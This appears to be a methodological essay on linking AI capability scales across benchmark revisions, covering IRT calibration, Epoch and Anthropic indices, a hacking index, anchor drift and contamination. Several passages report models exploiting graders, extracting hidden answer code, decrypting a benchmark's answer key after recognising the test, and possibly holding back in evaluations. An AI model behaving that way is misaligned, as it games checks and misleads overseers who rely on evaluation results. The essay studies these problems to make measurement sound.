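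These results are encouraging, but a developer of a hacking suite would work under worse conditions. One hundred anchors is more than twice the number of tasks in Cybench. On the six benchmarks, predictions were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable only at around 100. Habba and colleagues also added the datasets in random order, so the frozen difficulties in their experiment came from models that were well matched to the questions. Developers, however, mostly add harder tests as models improve.

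The errors were substantially larger when the anchors were the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones, rather than a spread of different question types. Such questions cluster in a narrow part of the scale and give little information about models outside it.

### Epoch AI's method

The best-known scale for AI models uses joint calibration. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

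$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, which describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is the two-parameter IRT formula with a whole benchmark in place of a single task.

As with any IRT scale, the results don't determine the zero or the unit. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving one benchmark, a test of common-sense reasoning called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4, with an estimated capability of 1.60, should therefore score about 83% on WinoGrande, and GPT-5, at 2.65, about 93%. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 4, the same two models should score about 17% and 93%. Because each benchmark has its own curve, these very different gains in score correspond to the same gain in capability.

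WinoGrande anchors the scale only by setting its units. Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks to each other. The table has 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so four-fifths of it is empty. To keep enough overlap, Ho and colleagues excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Using a different benchmark to fix the scale changed the estimates only a little.

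The calculation uses no release dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise over time. Capability still rose steadily, by about 0.55 units a year among the best models, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted, 95% of the estimates of the yearly rise were between 0.43 and 0.64. The general trend therefore doesn't depend on any one benchmark, but the choice of benchmarks alone makes its speed uncertain by about a fifth in either direction.

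The scale is least reliable for the newest benchmarks. Few models have done well on them, so most of the scores fall on the flat lower end of the curve. Ho and colleagues think the method therefore overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. If so, it probably also overestimates the capabilities of the strongest models, because a good score counts for more on a benchmark rated as harder. Later refits would then tend to lower those estimates.

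### When one benchmark becomes two

Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's total score because most published results include only the total. Analyzing individual tasks would have meant leaving out many benchmarks, including some of the easy and hard ones that extend the scale across several years.

The method therefore treats each benchmark as one observation, whether it has 40 tasks or 16,000 questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering both would double its weight without adding any new model answers.

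Suppose a model's score on one benchmark implies a capability of 2.0 and its score on another implies 2.6. With equal weights, its estimated capability is 2.3. If the evaluator enters the second benchmark as two separate halves, the estimate rises to 2.4. The increase of 0.1 equals about two months of progress at 0.55 units a year. This matters for a developer that revises its suites often, because it has to decide whether to treat each revised version as a new column or as the old one.

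Using results for single tasks would solve this problem, because splitting a benchmark doesn't change its total number of tasks. But each benchmark would then count roughly in proportion to its length, so a long knowledge test would far outweigh a hacking suite with 40 tasks. Analysts have to decide how much each benchmark should count, whichever method they use.

In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) measured how much such decisions matter. They collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which filled only 10% of the table of models and benchmarks. Their equating step, which is close to Epoch's, fits one S-shaped curve to each benchmark, uses the curves to estimate each model's ability, and repeats the two calculations six times.

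Lin and Lin then added four copies of one benchmark to the table and repeated the fit. With equal weights, models moved an average of 1.9 places in the ranking of 354. When benchmarks with similar descriptions shared their weight, the average fell to 0.6, although one model still moved 44 places. This weighting made the problem worse when only a quarter of the models had scores for the copies. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating the weights separately for each model, using the benchmarks it had scores for.

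Sharing the weight made the ranking more stable, but did not significantly improve its predictions of how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the calculation. Adding more benchmarks did significantly improve those predictions. For models with at least three scores on a standard set of ten benchmarks, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.80 when Lin and Lin used only those ten to 0.84 when they used every suitable benchmark. A retired suite is therefore worth keeping in the table, because it can still separate the weaker models even when the strongest all score near 100%.

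Adding more results helps less when they come from different versions of a benchmark. The equating step assumes that every score in a column comes from the same test under the same conditions. Lin and Lin found unresolved differences in settings within 38 benchmarks and removed those benchmarks, keeping the same models and the same 66 prediction targets. Predictions improved for both the large set of benchmarks and the standard ten, and the large set's advantage fell from 0.051 to 0.024. The removal also changed which subjects the benchmarks covered, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the settings. It suggests, though, that evaluators should separate versions before fitting the curves, since this can't be done from the fitted curves.

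### Anthropic's version of the index

In April 2026 Anthropic began to publish its own version of the index in its system cards, and used it to check whether AI progress was accelerating. This version covers about 300 models, most from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It counts each configuration of a model as a separate model, for example with and without written reasoning.

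The table therefore has two large blocks, one with public results for many companies' models and the other with internal results for Anthropic's models. Anthropic says that few evaluations and models connect the two blocks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. Comparing an Anthropic model with another company's model would depend heavily on those few connections. They matter much less for comparisons between Anthropic models, which are the only models used in Anthropic's trend line.

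To look for acceleration, Anthropic takes the models that set a new high when they appeared, fits one straight line before a breakpoint and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. This slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 across the three breakpoints Anthropic tried for Claude Mythos Preview.

A single jump can produce a range like that. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, and a new model arrives two months after the previous one and scores 6 points above the trend. Measured from the previous model, the index has risen by 8.5 points in two months, or 51 a year, which is 3.4 times the trend. Measured from a model released four months before that one, it has risen by 13.5 points in six months, or 27 a year, which is 1.8 times the trend. Both ratios come from the same 6-point jump, and neither shows whether growth will be faster afterward.

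Anthropic's method could also produce false alarms. Ho and colleagues tried a similar method on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, and it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Their simulations included dozens of models a year, while Anthropic's line goes through only a handful. Anthropic argued that the earlier trend had been steady enough to make a real departure visible, and attributed the jump to human research rather than to help from AI. It said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable choice could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

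Later cards support the view that this was a single jump. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were back on the old trend, and Opus 5 was above it. By September Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend line up once, and that progress had since continued at about the earlier pace. A forecaster who extended the April slopes would have predicted far more progress than occurred.

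The later cards also show joint calibration revising published scores. These are the scores that Anthropic gives in the text of three cards.

| Model | Opus 4.8 card | July 2026 card | September 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | – | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | – | – |
| Mythos Preview | 158.3 | – | – |
| Mythos 5 | – | 161.3 | 159.46 |
| Opus 5 | – | 162.1 | 160.73 |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 161.98 |

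Anthropic warns that it reruns the whole calculation for each report. Each column is therefore a consistent series, but mixing columns brings back the problem that the index was meant to solve. For example, Mythos 5.1's September score is 0.1 points below Opus 5's July score, yet in the September calculation Mythos 5.1 is 1.25 points ahead. The shifts of 1.4 and 1.8 points between reports are well within the error bars, as Anthropic notes, but they are larger than the gap between the two models.

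The scores changed partly because the later card used more benchmarks, 64 instead of 40 for Opus 5 and 97 instead of 67 for Mythos 5. Both scores fell by similar amounts, possibly because Anthropic's method had overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, as Ho and colleagues suspect their own method does. The drop could also come from the way Anthropic fixes the scale, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of exactly 130. If new results change that model's estimated position relative to the others, every other score moves.

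For Opus 4.8, Anthropic had results on only 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25. It recalculated the scores for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on the same 11, so the three scores in the first column are comparable. No model has a score in both that column and the July one, so a reader who wants to join them has to take values from the charts. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read from a chart for the first version of the index, which Anthropic had published only as a plot.

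Anthropic's error bars are also probably too narrow. Anthropic repeats the calculation 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. Any two of these samples share most of their benchmarks, so their results differ less than those from two independent sets would. For a simple average, the true sampling error is about twice what this procedure gives. The reported interval for Mythos 5.1, from 158.2 to 169.0, already includes every other score in the table from Mythos Preview upwards.

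### Epoch's hacking index

An index of general capability gives little information about how close a model is to a hacking threshold. The closest thing to a linked series for a dangerous capability is the index in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks from developers, outside testers and the UK AI Security Institute. Epoch had to work from published results and decide what counted as the same test for each benchmark.

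OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges had changed the most. OpenAI tested models up to o3 on the original setup, and GPT-5 and later models on a refactored one. Epoch entered the two setups as separate benchmarks so that scores from one don't distort the other's curve. But no model has been tested on both, so OpenAI's own series has a break, and the index can connect the two setups only through results on other benchmarks.

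Where OpenAI's system cards gave different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, Epoch used the most recent. This is sensible if the latest score reflects a repaired grader or a better harness. But if a developer repairs a grader and rescores only its latest models, the benchmark's scores will mix two versions and the repair will look like progress. Entering the two versions separately, as Epoch did for the refactored challenges, avoids this if enough models have scores on each version.

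Epoch also adjusted for tasks that no model can solve. The formula assumes that a strong enough model would score 100%, so unsolvable tasks would make strong models look weaker than they are. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60–70% of the benchmark's 898 software flaws allow the full attack that counts as success. Epoch therefore treated 65% as the maximum and divided every ExploitGym score by 0.65. A model that succeeded on 300 flaws would get 51% instead of 33%. For CyberGym, Epoch set the maximum at 95%.

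The exact cap has little effect on a weak model's adjusted score but a large effect when the raw score is close to the cap. A raw score of 30% becomes 46% with a cap of 65% and 43% with a cap of 70%, a difference of 0.13 logits. A raw score of 60% becomes 92% or 86%, a difference of 0.69 logits. Epoch found that its results were not sensitive to any ExploitGym cap of 50% or more. That could change once models get close to the maximum, and evaluators will then need to check the cap by examining each flaw individually.

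The benchmarks' scoring rules differ too. Most use the success rate on a single try, but on OpenAI's simulated networks a model gets credit if it succeeds in any of 16 tries, and on a test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency, if it succeeds in any of eight. This isn't a problem as long as each benchmark uses the same rule for every model, because each benchmark has its own curve.

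The UK institute sorts its capture-the-flag challenges into four levels of difficulty, and Epoch entered each level as a separate benchmark. This distorts the results less than an arbitrary split would, because if a model scores near 100% on the easy levels and mid-range on a hard one, its estimate depends mostly on the hard one. Epoch also considered entering each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws separately, which would have given that one benchmark more entries than all the others combined, but decided against it.

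On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Mythos Preview was very likely ahead of the trend, but its lead could plausibly be as short as three months or as long as a year.

Epoch scored an early snapshot of Mythos Preview separately from the one Anthropic released in April. The early snapshot was very close to GPT-5.5, which Epoch thinks explains why some people saw little difference between the two companies' models. If Epoch had merged the snapshots, it would have used results from the weaker one to estimate the stronger one. New benchmarks also mattered, because several of the earlier ones were nearly saturated and the gap became clear only with harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

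### One number for several skills

All of these indices give each model a single score, although models have more than one skill. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and show where their method fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Ho and colleagues also cite another analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second dimension behind the scores that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Its author called this dimension "Claudiness".

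The objection is a limited problem for a chart of general progress. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the single number explained an average of 71% of the variation between models, so most of the difference between an old model and a new one shows up on almost any test. The objection is a much bigger problem when the index is used to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a developer improved only its model's hacking, a general index would rise very little, because hacking benchmarks are a small part of it.

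Limiting an index to one domain addresses that version of the objection. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics alongside its general index, which has grown to 41 benchmarks. The hacking index also covers a single domain, in this case a dangerous capability.

A single domain also contains several skills. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it, and the hacking index mostly measures exploit building. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it turned to other evidence, such as a surge in reported flaws at organizations that used Mythos Preview. It couldn't tell how much of the surge came from a better model and how much from higher spending on the search. It concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in building exploits and perhaps only a modest one in finding flaws, a difference the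 index could not have shown.

Averaging skill scores is particularly misleading when an attack needs every skill. Suppose one model finds a flaw 90% of the time but can exploit it only 10% of the time, and another succeeds at each step 50% of the time. Both average 50%. If the steps are independent, the first model completes 9% of attacks and the second completes 25%. Tests of whole attacks, such as those on simulated networks, measure this completion rate directly, unlike an index made of separate skills.

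Multidimensional IRT goes further than domain indices by giving each model several abilities and each task a separate weight for each ability. Habba and colleagues used multidimensional IRT in their tests, so fixed-parameter calibration works with more than one dimension. But they had about 400 models, and the attempt described earlier to fit two abilities to 15 benchmarks gave unstable results for 14 of them. The usual multidimensional formula also adds the abilities together, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. The formula would therefore misjudge the two attackers in the example, as an average does.

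More dimensions also leave more of the scale undetermined. With two abilities, an evaluator can rotate the axes without changing any prediction, just as they can move the zero of a one-dimensional scale. Refitting the model could therefore turn a "cryptography" axis into a mix of cryptography and web attacks unless the evaluator fixes the axes, for example by requiring certain anchor tasks to depend on only one ability.

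A developer with few models can take the simpler approach of fitting a single number for each model, then publishing the gap between the model's predicted and actual scores on every benchmark, as Ho and colleagues do in their charts. This requires no extra runs, and it can reveal specific strengths. For example, a model that scores above its prediction on every exploit benchmark and below it on the rest has a specific strength in hacking.

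## When an anchor task stops being a fixed point

Linking scores through anchor tasks assumes that the tasks' relative difficulty is the same for old and new models. If one anchor becomes much easier than the others for a reason other than greater capability, such as a leaked solution, this change, called anchor drift, will look like progress in the linked scores.

In the earlier example with five anchors, each anchor was 0.6 easier in the new calibration, so the developer added 0.6 to the new models' abilities. Suppose the solution to the hardest anchor has leaked into the new models' training data, and its new difficulty is −0.3 instead of 1.2. The average new difficulty falls from −0.2 to −0.5, which raises the shift from 0.6 to 0.9. Every new model then ends up 0.3 too high on the old scale, including any that were not trained on the solution. With 20 anchors, the same leak would raise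 the shift by less than 0.1.

Examiners call this problem item parameter drift and usually study much smaller changes. Bilicioglu Gunes and Zeybekoglu Yesil (2026), in *Examining the joint impact of missing data mechanisms and item parameter drift*, simulated a 40-question test with eight anchors and 2,000 examinees per form. Making one or two anchors harder by 0.25 or 0.5 made the link noisier but barely biased it. When weaker examinees also skipped more questions, the combined error was larger than the sum of the errors from each problem alone. AI evaluators could have a similar problem if weaker models' runs crash more often and the evaluators exclude those runs.

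### Why an unedited task gets easier or harder

Leaked solutions can affect most new models at once. OpenAI found signs of memorized SWE-bench Verified tasks in every leading model it tested. Questions with wrong answer keys can help detect such leaks, because a strong model should rarely give the same wrong answer as the key unless it has learned the key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such questions in seven benchmarks. One model, built to judge other models' answers, agreed with the faulty keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel say the cause could be leaked questions or tuning the model too closely to the benchmarks, and that the answers alone can't show which.

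Developers can also train on tasks that resemble the anchors. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could raise its models' time horizons by training them on hacking contests, because METR's task collection has public descriptions and includes many such contests. This training makes a model better at hacking contests, so much of the gain is progress if the suite is meant to measure hacking, but it is mostly drift if the suite is meant to measure general autonomy.

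Token limits change the difficulty of some tasks much more than others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models solved about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers gave it 10 million tokens instead of two million. If a developer raises the limit between versions, tasks that need long runs become easier while short ones barely change. METR's comparison of two harnesses showed that a new harness can also have uneven effects.

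According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that its results stay comparable. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* argues that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. An evaluator can use runs at the old limit to link scores and longer runs to judge how close a model is to a threshold.

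Some new models pass tasks by exploiting the grader. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that agents with coding tools and internet access have many unintended ways to solve a task. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR detected more of this behavior in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted such runs as failures, but the estimate exceeded the range METR considers reliable when it counted them as successes.

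Counting every exploit as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without the exploit. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found 11 cases in which Opus 4.6, working as a team of agents, had reached the answer in an unintended way. After Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, Opus 4.6 still solved eight. Anthropic also reran 11 problems for Sonnet 4.6, which solved only five. Marking all 11 as failures for each model would therefore have penalized Opus 4.6, the stronger model, more.

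The web also changes between releases. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a forum discussion of an Anthropic post, quotes the example of shopping sites that turn search queries into permanent web pages, even when they sell nothing that matches. One model's searches can therefore leave clues for the next. A developer can avoid this drift by testing models on a saved copy of the relevant pages.

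Models may also recognize a test. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes how the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the answers. Recognizing the test raised the model's score in that case, but it could also lower a score. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may moderate their performance in evaluations. If a model held back only on the anchor tasks, its linked scores would be too low.

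### Comparing anchors with one another

The simplest test for drift is to link the two versions and then compare each anchor's old and new difficulties on the same scale. In the example with the leak, after the shift of 0.9, the hardest anchor looks 1.2 easier than before and the other four look 0.3 harder, although those four haven't changed. The developer can remove the anchor whose difficulty changed most, link again, and repeat until no anchor stands out, a procedure psychometricians call purification. In this example, one round restores the correct shift of 0.6.

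With few models, random error can hide even a large drift. Suppose four old models and four new ones each try an anchor task once, and about half of the runs succeed. Even if the developer knows the models' abilities exactly, the difference between the anchor's old and new difficulties has a standard error of about 1.4. A leak that makes the task 1.5 easier would be hard to distinguish from chance. Ten runs per model would reduce the standard error to about 0.45, making the change in difficulty easy to detect. But the developer still couldn't tell whether the solution had leaked or these four new models were unusually good at that kind of task.

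Testing many anchors also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a developer with 20 sound anchors has a 64% chance of flagging at least one. *Evaluating Different Equating Setups in the Continuous Item Pool Calibration* simulated tests with no drift and, in most conditions, still flagged about 5% of the shared questions. A failed test is therefore a reason to read an anchor's transcripts before removing it, especially if the developer has few anchors.

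Examiners with more data also test for differential item functioning, in which a question is easier for one group than for another of equal ability. The Mantel-Haenszel test sorts test-takers by score and compares the groups within each score level. Here is an invented example with 40 models and one anchor.

| Score on the other tasks | New models, solved / failed | Old models, solved / failed | Odds ratio |
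|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 6 / 4 | 3 / 7 | 3.5 |
| 60–80% | 8 / 2 | 5 / 5 | 4.0 |

At level *k*, let *A* and *B* be the numbers of new models that solved and failed the anchor, *C* and *D* the same numbers for old models, and *N* the total. The combined odds ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k} = \frac{42/20 + 40/20}{12/20 + 10/20} \approx 3.7$$

The odds that a new model solves this anchor are therefore almost four times those of an old model with a similar score. If the anchor hadn't drifted, the ratio would be close to 1.

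Logistic regression uses an estimate of each model's ability θ instead of score levels:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\theta + \beta_2 G$$

*G* is 1 for new models and 0 for old ones, so β<sub>2</sub> measures how much easier the task is for new models than for old models of the same ability. For the leaked anchor in the five-task example, β<sub>2</sub> would be 1.5.

Both tests need old and new models of similar ability, which may be scarce. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried to detect leaks by comparing models from before and after each benchmark's release. In a set of 12 models, nine of the 11 benchmarks had no earlier model. They then tried 69 models, but the earlier ones were few and weak. On GSM8K, the estimated advantage of the later models was +1.7 or −0.8, depending on how they weighted the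 questions. They got a stable estimate only for a benchmark released midway through the series, with comparable models before and after it.

### When most anchors drift together

Suppose the three hardest anchors in the five-task example have all leaked, and each is 1.5 easier for new models. The differences between old and new difficulties are then 0.6, 0.6, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.1. Because the three leaked tasks have the same difference, a developer who trusts the majority would discard the two sound tasks and estimate a shift of 2.1, which is 1.5 too high. If all five had leaked, every difference would be 2.1, and the developer couldn't detect the leak by comparing them.

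Choosing anchors from a larger pool helps only while enough stable tasks remain. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) simulated this with a procedure that picks 40 anchors from 315 prompts. As more of the prompts drifted, the procedure picked more drifting prompts as anchors, even though it was still about as good at distinguishing them from stable ones.

A developer can look for shared drift by giving models rewritten versions of the anchors. A model that has memorized a question should do worse on the rewritten version, while a model that has the skill should do about equally well on both. Xiao and Cheng tested this on small models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. On average, this training raised accuracy on the original questions by 19 percentage points more than on the paraphrases. Training on legitimate data had almost no effect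 on this gap. The comparison missed models that had been trained on the paraphrases.

Paraphrasing can also change a question's difficulty. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, even the clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrased questions. Without a clean model for comparison, a tester would have mistaken the drop for widespread memorization.

Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models on the original questions and again on the paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, so memorization had barely affected the order. This is reassuring for leaderboards but less so for linking because, as Xiao and Cheng acknowledge, their method can't detect memorization that all the models share. If every new model has memorized an anchor and no old model has, the ranking within each generation can stay the same while the link exaggerates the gap between generations.

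To measure that exaggeration, a developer has to run old models on the rewritten anchors too. Suppose old models solve 40% of the original anchors and 36% of the rewritten ones, while new models solve 80% and 60%. Rewriting lowers the old models' score by 4 points and the new models' by 20, so about 16 points of the new models' 40-point lead on the original anchors probably come from memorization.

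### The anchor audit in *The Price of Intelligence*

Zhu (2026) tested the anchors of a capability scale much like Epoch's index. *The Price of Intelligence* (first released in August, revised in November) uses the scale to estimate how fast AI prices fell after adjusting for capability. The scale combines 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks, ten of which serve as anchors that connect older and newer models. Zhu used fixed-parameter calibration, so any fault in the anchors affects the whole scale.

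For each anchor, Zhu tested whether scores differed between groups of models after accounting for ability and for scores bunching near 100%. The main analysis compared models released before the benchmark with those released after it, because only the later ones could have trained on it. The alternative analysis grouped models by calendar year.

| Anchor benchmark | Scores from earlier / later models | Split at benchmark's release | Split by calendar year |
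|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 25 / 136 | Flagged | Passed |
| METR time horizons | 21 / 28 | Flagged | Too few models |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 48 / 182 | Flagged | Passed |
| GPQA Diamond | 7 / 248 | Too few models | Flagged |
| GSM8K | 1 / 161 | Too few models | Flagged |
| ARC | 0 / 133 | Too few models | Flagged |
| HellaSwag | 0 / 107 | Too few models | Flagged |
| MMLU | 0 / 215 | Too few models | Flagged |
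| WinoGrande | 0 / 137 | Too few models | Flagged |
| MATH Level 5 | 0 / 108 | Too few models | Passed |

In the main design, Zhu could test only three of the ten anchors, for lack of earlier models, and all three were flagged. In the alternative design, six of nine were flagged. Only MATH Level 5 avoided a flag in both designs, and it was tested only once. Zhu considers the flags consistent with leaked questions but points out that models from different years also differ in other ways. For example, newer models might be better at mathematics than their general ability would suggest, which would also make a mathematics benchmark look easier for them.

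Zhu's main price index includes the six anchors flagged by calendar year, and Zhu then recalculated everything without them. The two scales ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.998, but the distances between models changed. In the main analysis, capability-adjusted prices fell by 40% a year with all ten anchors and 29% without the six, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version that treats the capability estimates as exact, the annual fall was 59% with the six anchors and 32% without them, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

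Keeping the flagged anchors was reasonable because three of the four anchors left after removing them had also been flagged, in the main design. Publishing both results shows readers how much the result depends on which anchors are kept. Anyone who forecasts capabilities from a linked scale should also publish both, because a forecast depends on the distances between models as well as their order, and a near-perfect rank correlation is very weak evidence that those distances are right.

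### Filtering out memorized solutions

Developers can also look for memorization in a model's solutions. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic describes doing this for three versions of SWE-bench. It had a Claude model compare every attempted solution with the reference solution and estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the attempted solution was memorized. Copied comments or unusual choices in the code counted as evidence, but similarities that any competent programmer would produce did not. A separate rule flagged long stretches of identical comments. If any attempt by any model looked memorized, Anthropic removed the problem for all the models.

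Since no cutoff is obviously right, Anthropic tried the whole range. Without the filter, Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on Multilingual, a version with more programming languages. At the reference cutoff of 0.7, the filter removed 8–15% of the problems in each suite and reduced the lead by at most 3.5 points, leaving at least 6 points on each suite. Anthropic concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement.

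That conclusion seems right for the comparison as a whole, but the flagged problems would make poor anchors. When Anthropic put them back, the earlier models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder problems. It is also consistent with a stronger model solving more hard problems, and we can't tell from the pass rates which explanation is right.

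The filter can miss a model that has memorized the main idea of a solution but writes different code. Even obvious copying can be hard to interpret, as in one attempt where the model developed and tested its own solution before reproducing the reference solution's exact helper functions. A developer that filters its anchors this way could calculate the link at several cutoffs. If the shift hardly changes, the copying the filter can detect isn't distorting the link much.

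Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, in its training data. It rewrote 100 of the questions, for example by asking for the second-lowest value instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competitors' models all scored higher on the rewritten questions, so memorization probably contributed little. Anthropic couldn't write enough comparable variants for MMMU-Pro, another test with images, and left its score out of the card.

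### Checking one model's pattern of results

Person-fit statistics measure how well a single model's successes and failures match what its ability predicts. A model that solves three of the five anchors in the earlier example should usually solve the three easiest. Under the Rasch model with the old difficulties, solving only the three easiest is 60 times as likely as solving only the three hardest, whatever the model's ability. A model that solves only the three hardest may have seen leaked solutions to them or deliberately failed the easy ones.

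*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested a person-fit statistic on models instructed to behave differently during an evaluation. The test used 196 harmful requests, and the instructions made the models more cautious than usual. The statistic flagged 90% of runs in which a model changed its behaviour only in its weakest category and 97% of runs in which it changed only after a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the model was more cautious on every request, because that model looks like an ordinary model with a different ability.

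Fortunately, the changes that are easiest to detect are also the most harmful to a link. A model that holds back only on certain tasks changes the anchors' relative difficulties, whereas one that holds back equally on all tasks gets a score that is too low but leaves those difficulties roughly the same. However, the statistic's threshold flags 10% of genuine models, so a developer that tests eight of them has a 57% chance of at least one false alarm. The experiment also didn't include models trained to avoid detection, and a suite of 40 tasks provides far less information than 196 requests.

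Comparing a model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the runs with uniform changes. This doesn't work for a new model, which has no earlier estimate, but it can help check whether a company has changed a common model since the tester last used it through the company's online service. Comparing individual answers with stored ones is more precise, and correctly identified 13 of 14 models from their answers to 500 questions each.

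### Public and secret anchors

Public anchors can leak, and developers can train on similar tasks. Partial secrecy may not help much. *How to game the METR plot* notes that outsiders don't know exactly which tasks METR uses for its time horizons, but that the public list is short enough for a developer to prepare for every task on it.

The main argument for public anchors is that outsiders can find their faults. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro, another company's suite, because the tasks it reviewed were public. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used patterns in models' answers to flag suspicious questions in nine benchmarks. Experts who read the flagged questions confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. When anchors are secret, outsiders have to take the developer's word that the tasks work and that nobody has changed them. Anthropic's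 argument about memorization has this weakness where it relies on gains on internal benchmarks that readers can't inspect.

Supporters of secret anchors can reply that inspecting a task helps little once new models have memorized it. Some checks also don't require the tasks. Land and Bikel's method, for example, needs only each model's result on every question. A developer could keep the tasks secret and publish those results under permanent task numbers, so outsiders could test for drift. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether a grader accepts wrong solutions, so an independent evaluator would need to see the tasks to check that.

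Secret anchors can leak too. An outside evaluator that tests a model through a company's online service has to send the tasks to that company. If the model can search the web, its queries may also end up on public pages, as happened with BrowseComp.

A developer can keep some anchors public and others secret, and compare how much new models outscore old ones on each set. Suppose the lead is 20 points on the public anchors and 12 on the secret ones. If the two sets cover the same skills at the same difficulty, the extra 8 points suggest that the public anchors have drifted, and the developer should use only the secret ones for the link.

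## How much error a link adds, and how to plan a revision

A link still has some error after a developer removes drifted anchors, because the developer estimates the link from a limited number of tasks, models and runs. This linking error goes into every score the link converts, so averaging over more new models doesn't remove it. If a link places one new model 0.3 units too high on the old scale, it places all the new models about 0.3 too high. This hardly affects comparisons between new models, but comparisons between a new model and an old one are off by about 0.3.

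### Where the error comes from

| Source | How to estimate it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks serve as anchors | Recalculate the link with random selections of the anchors | More anchors |
| Which models the link uses | Leave out one model at a time | More models, over a wider range of ability |
| Chance differences between runs | Repeat the runs | More runs |
| Choice of statistical method | Recalculate with other reasonable methods | Nothing, but the developer can report the range |

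Suppose the first three sources contribute standard errors of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If these errors are independent, the total is √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.3. Quadrupling the runs per task halves the smallest error but lowers the total only to 0.29. Spreading the original number of runs over four times as many anchors lowers the total to 0.24.

More runs are still worthwhile when a developer has done only one per task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separated the noise between runs from the noise due to the choice of questions, and found that the noise between runs is typically larger when two models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models that score about 50% must differ by 11 percentage points to be distinguishable if the tester ignores that both answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question and averaging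 over many runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Once the noise between runs is small, the choice of questions limits how small a difference the tester can detect.

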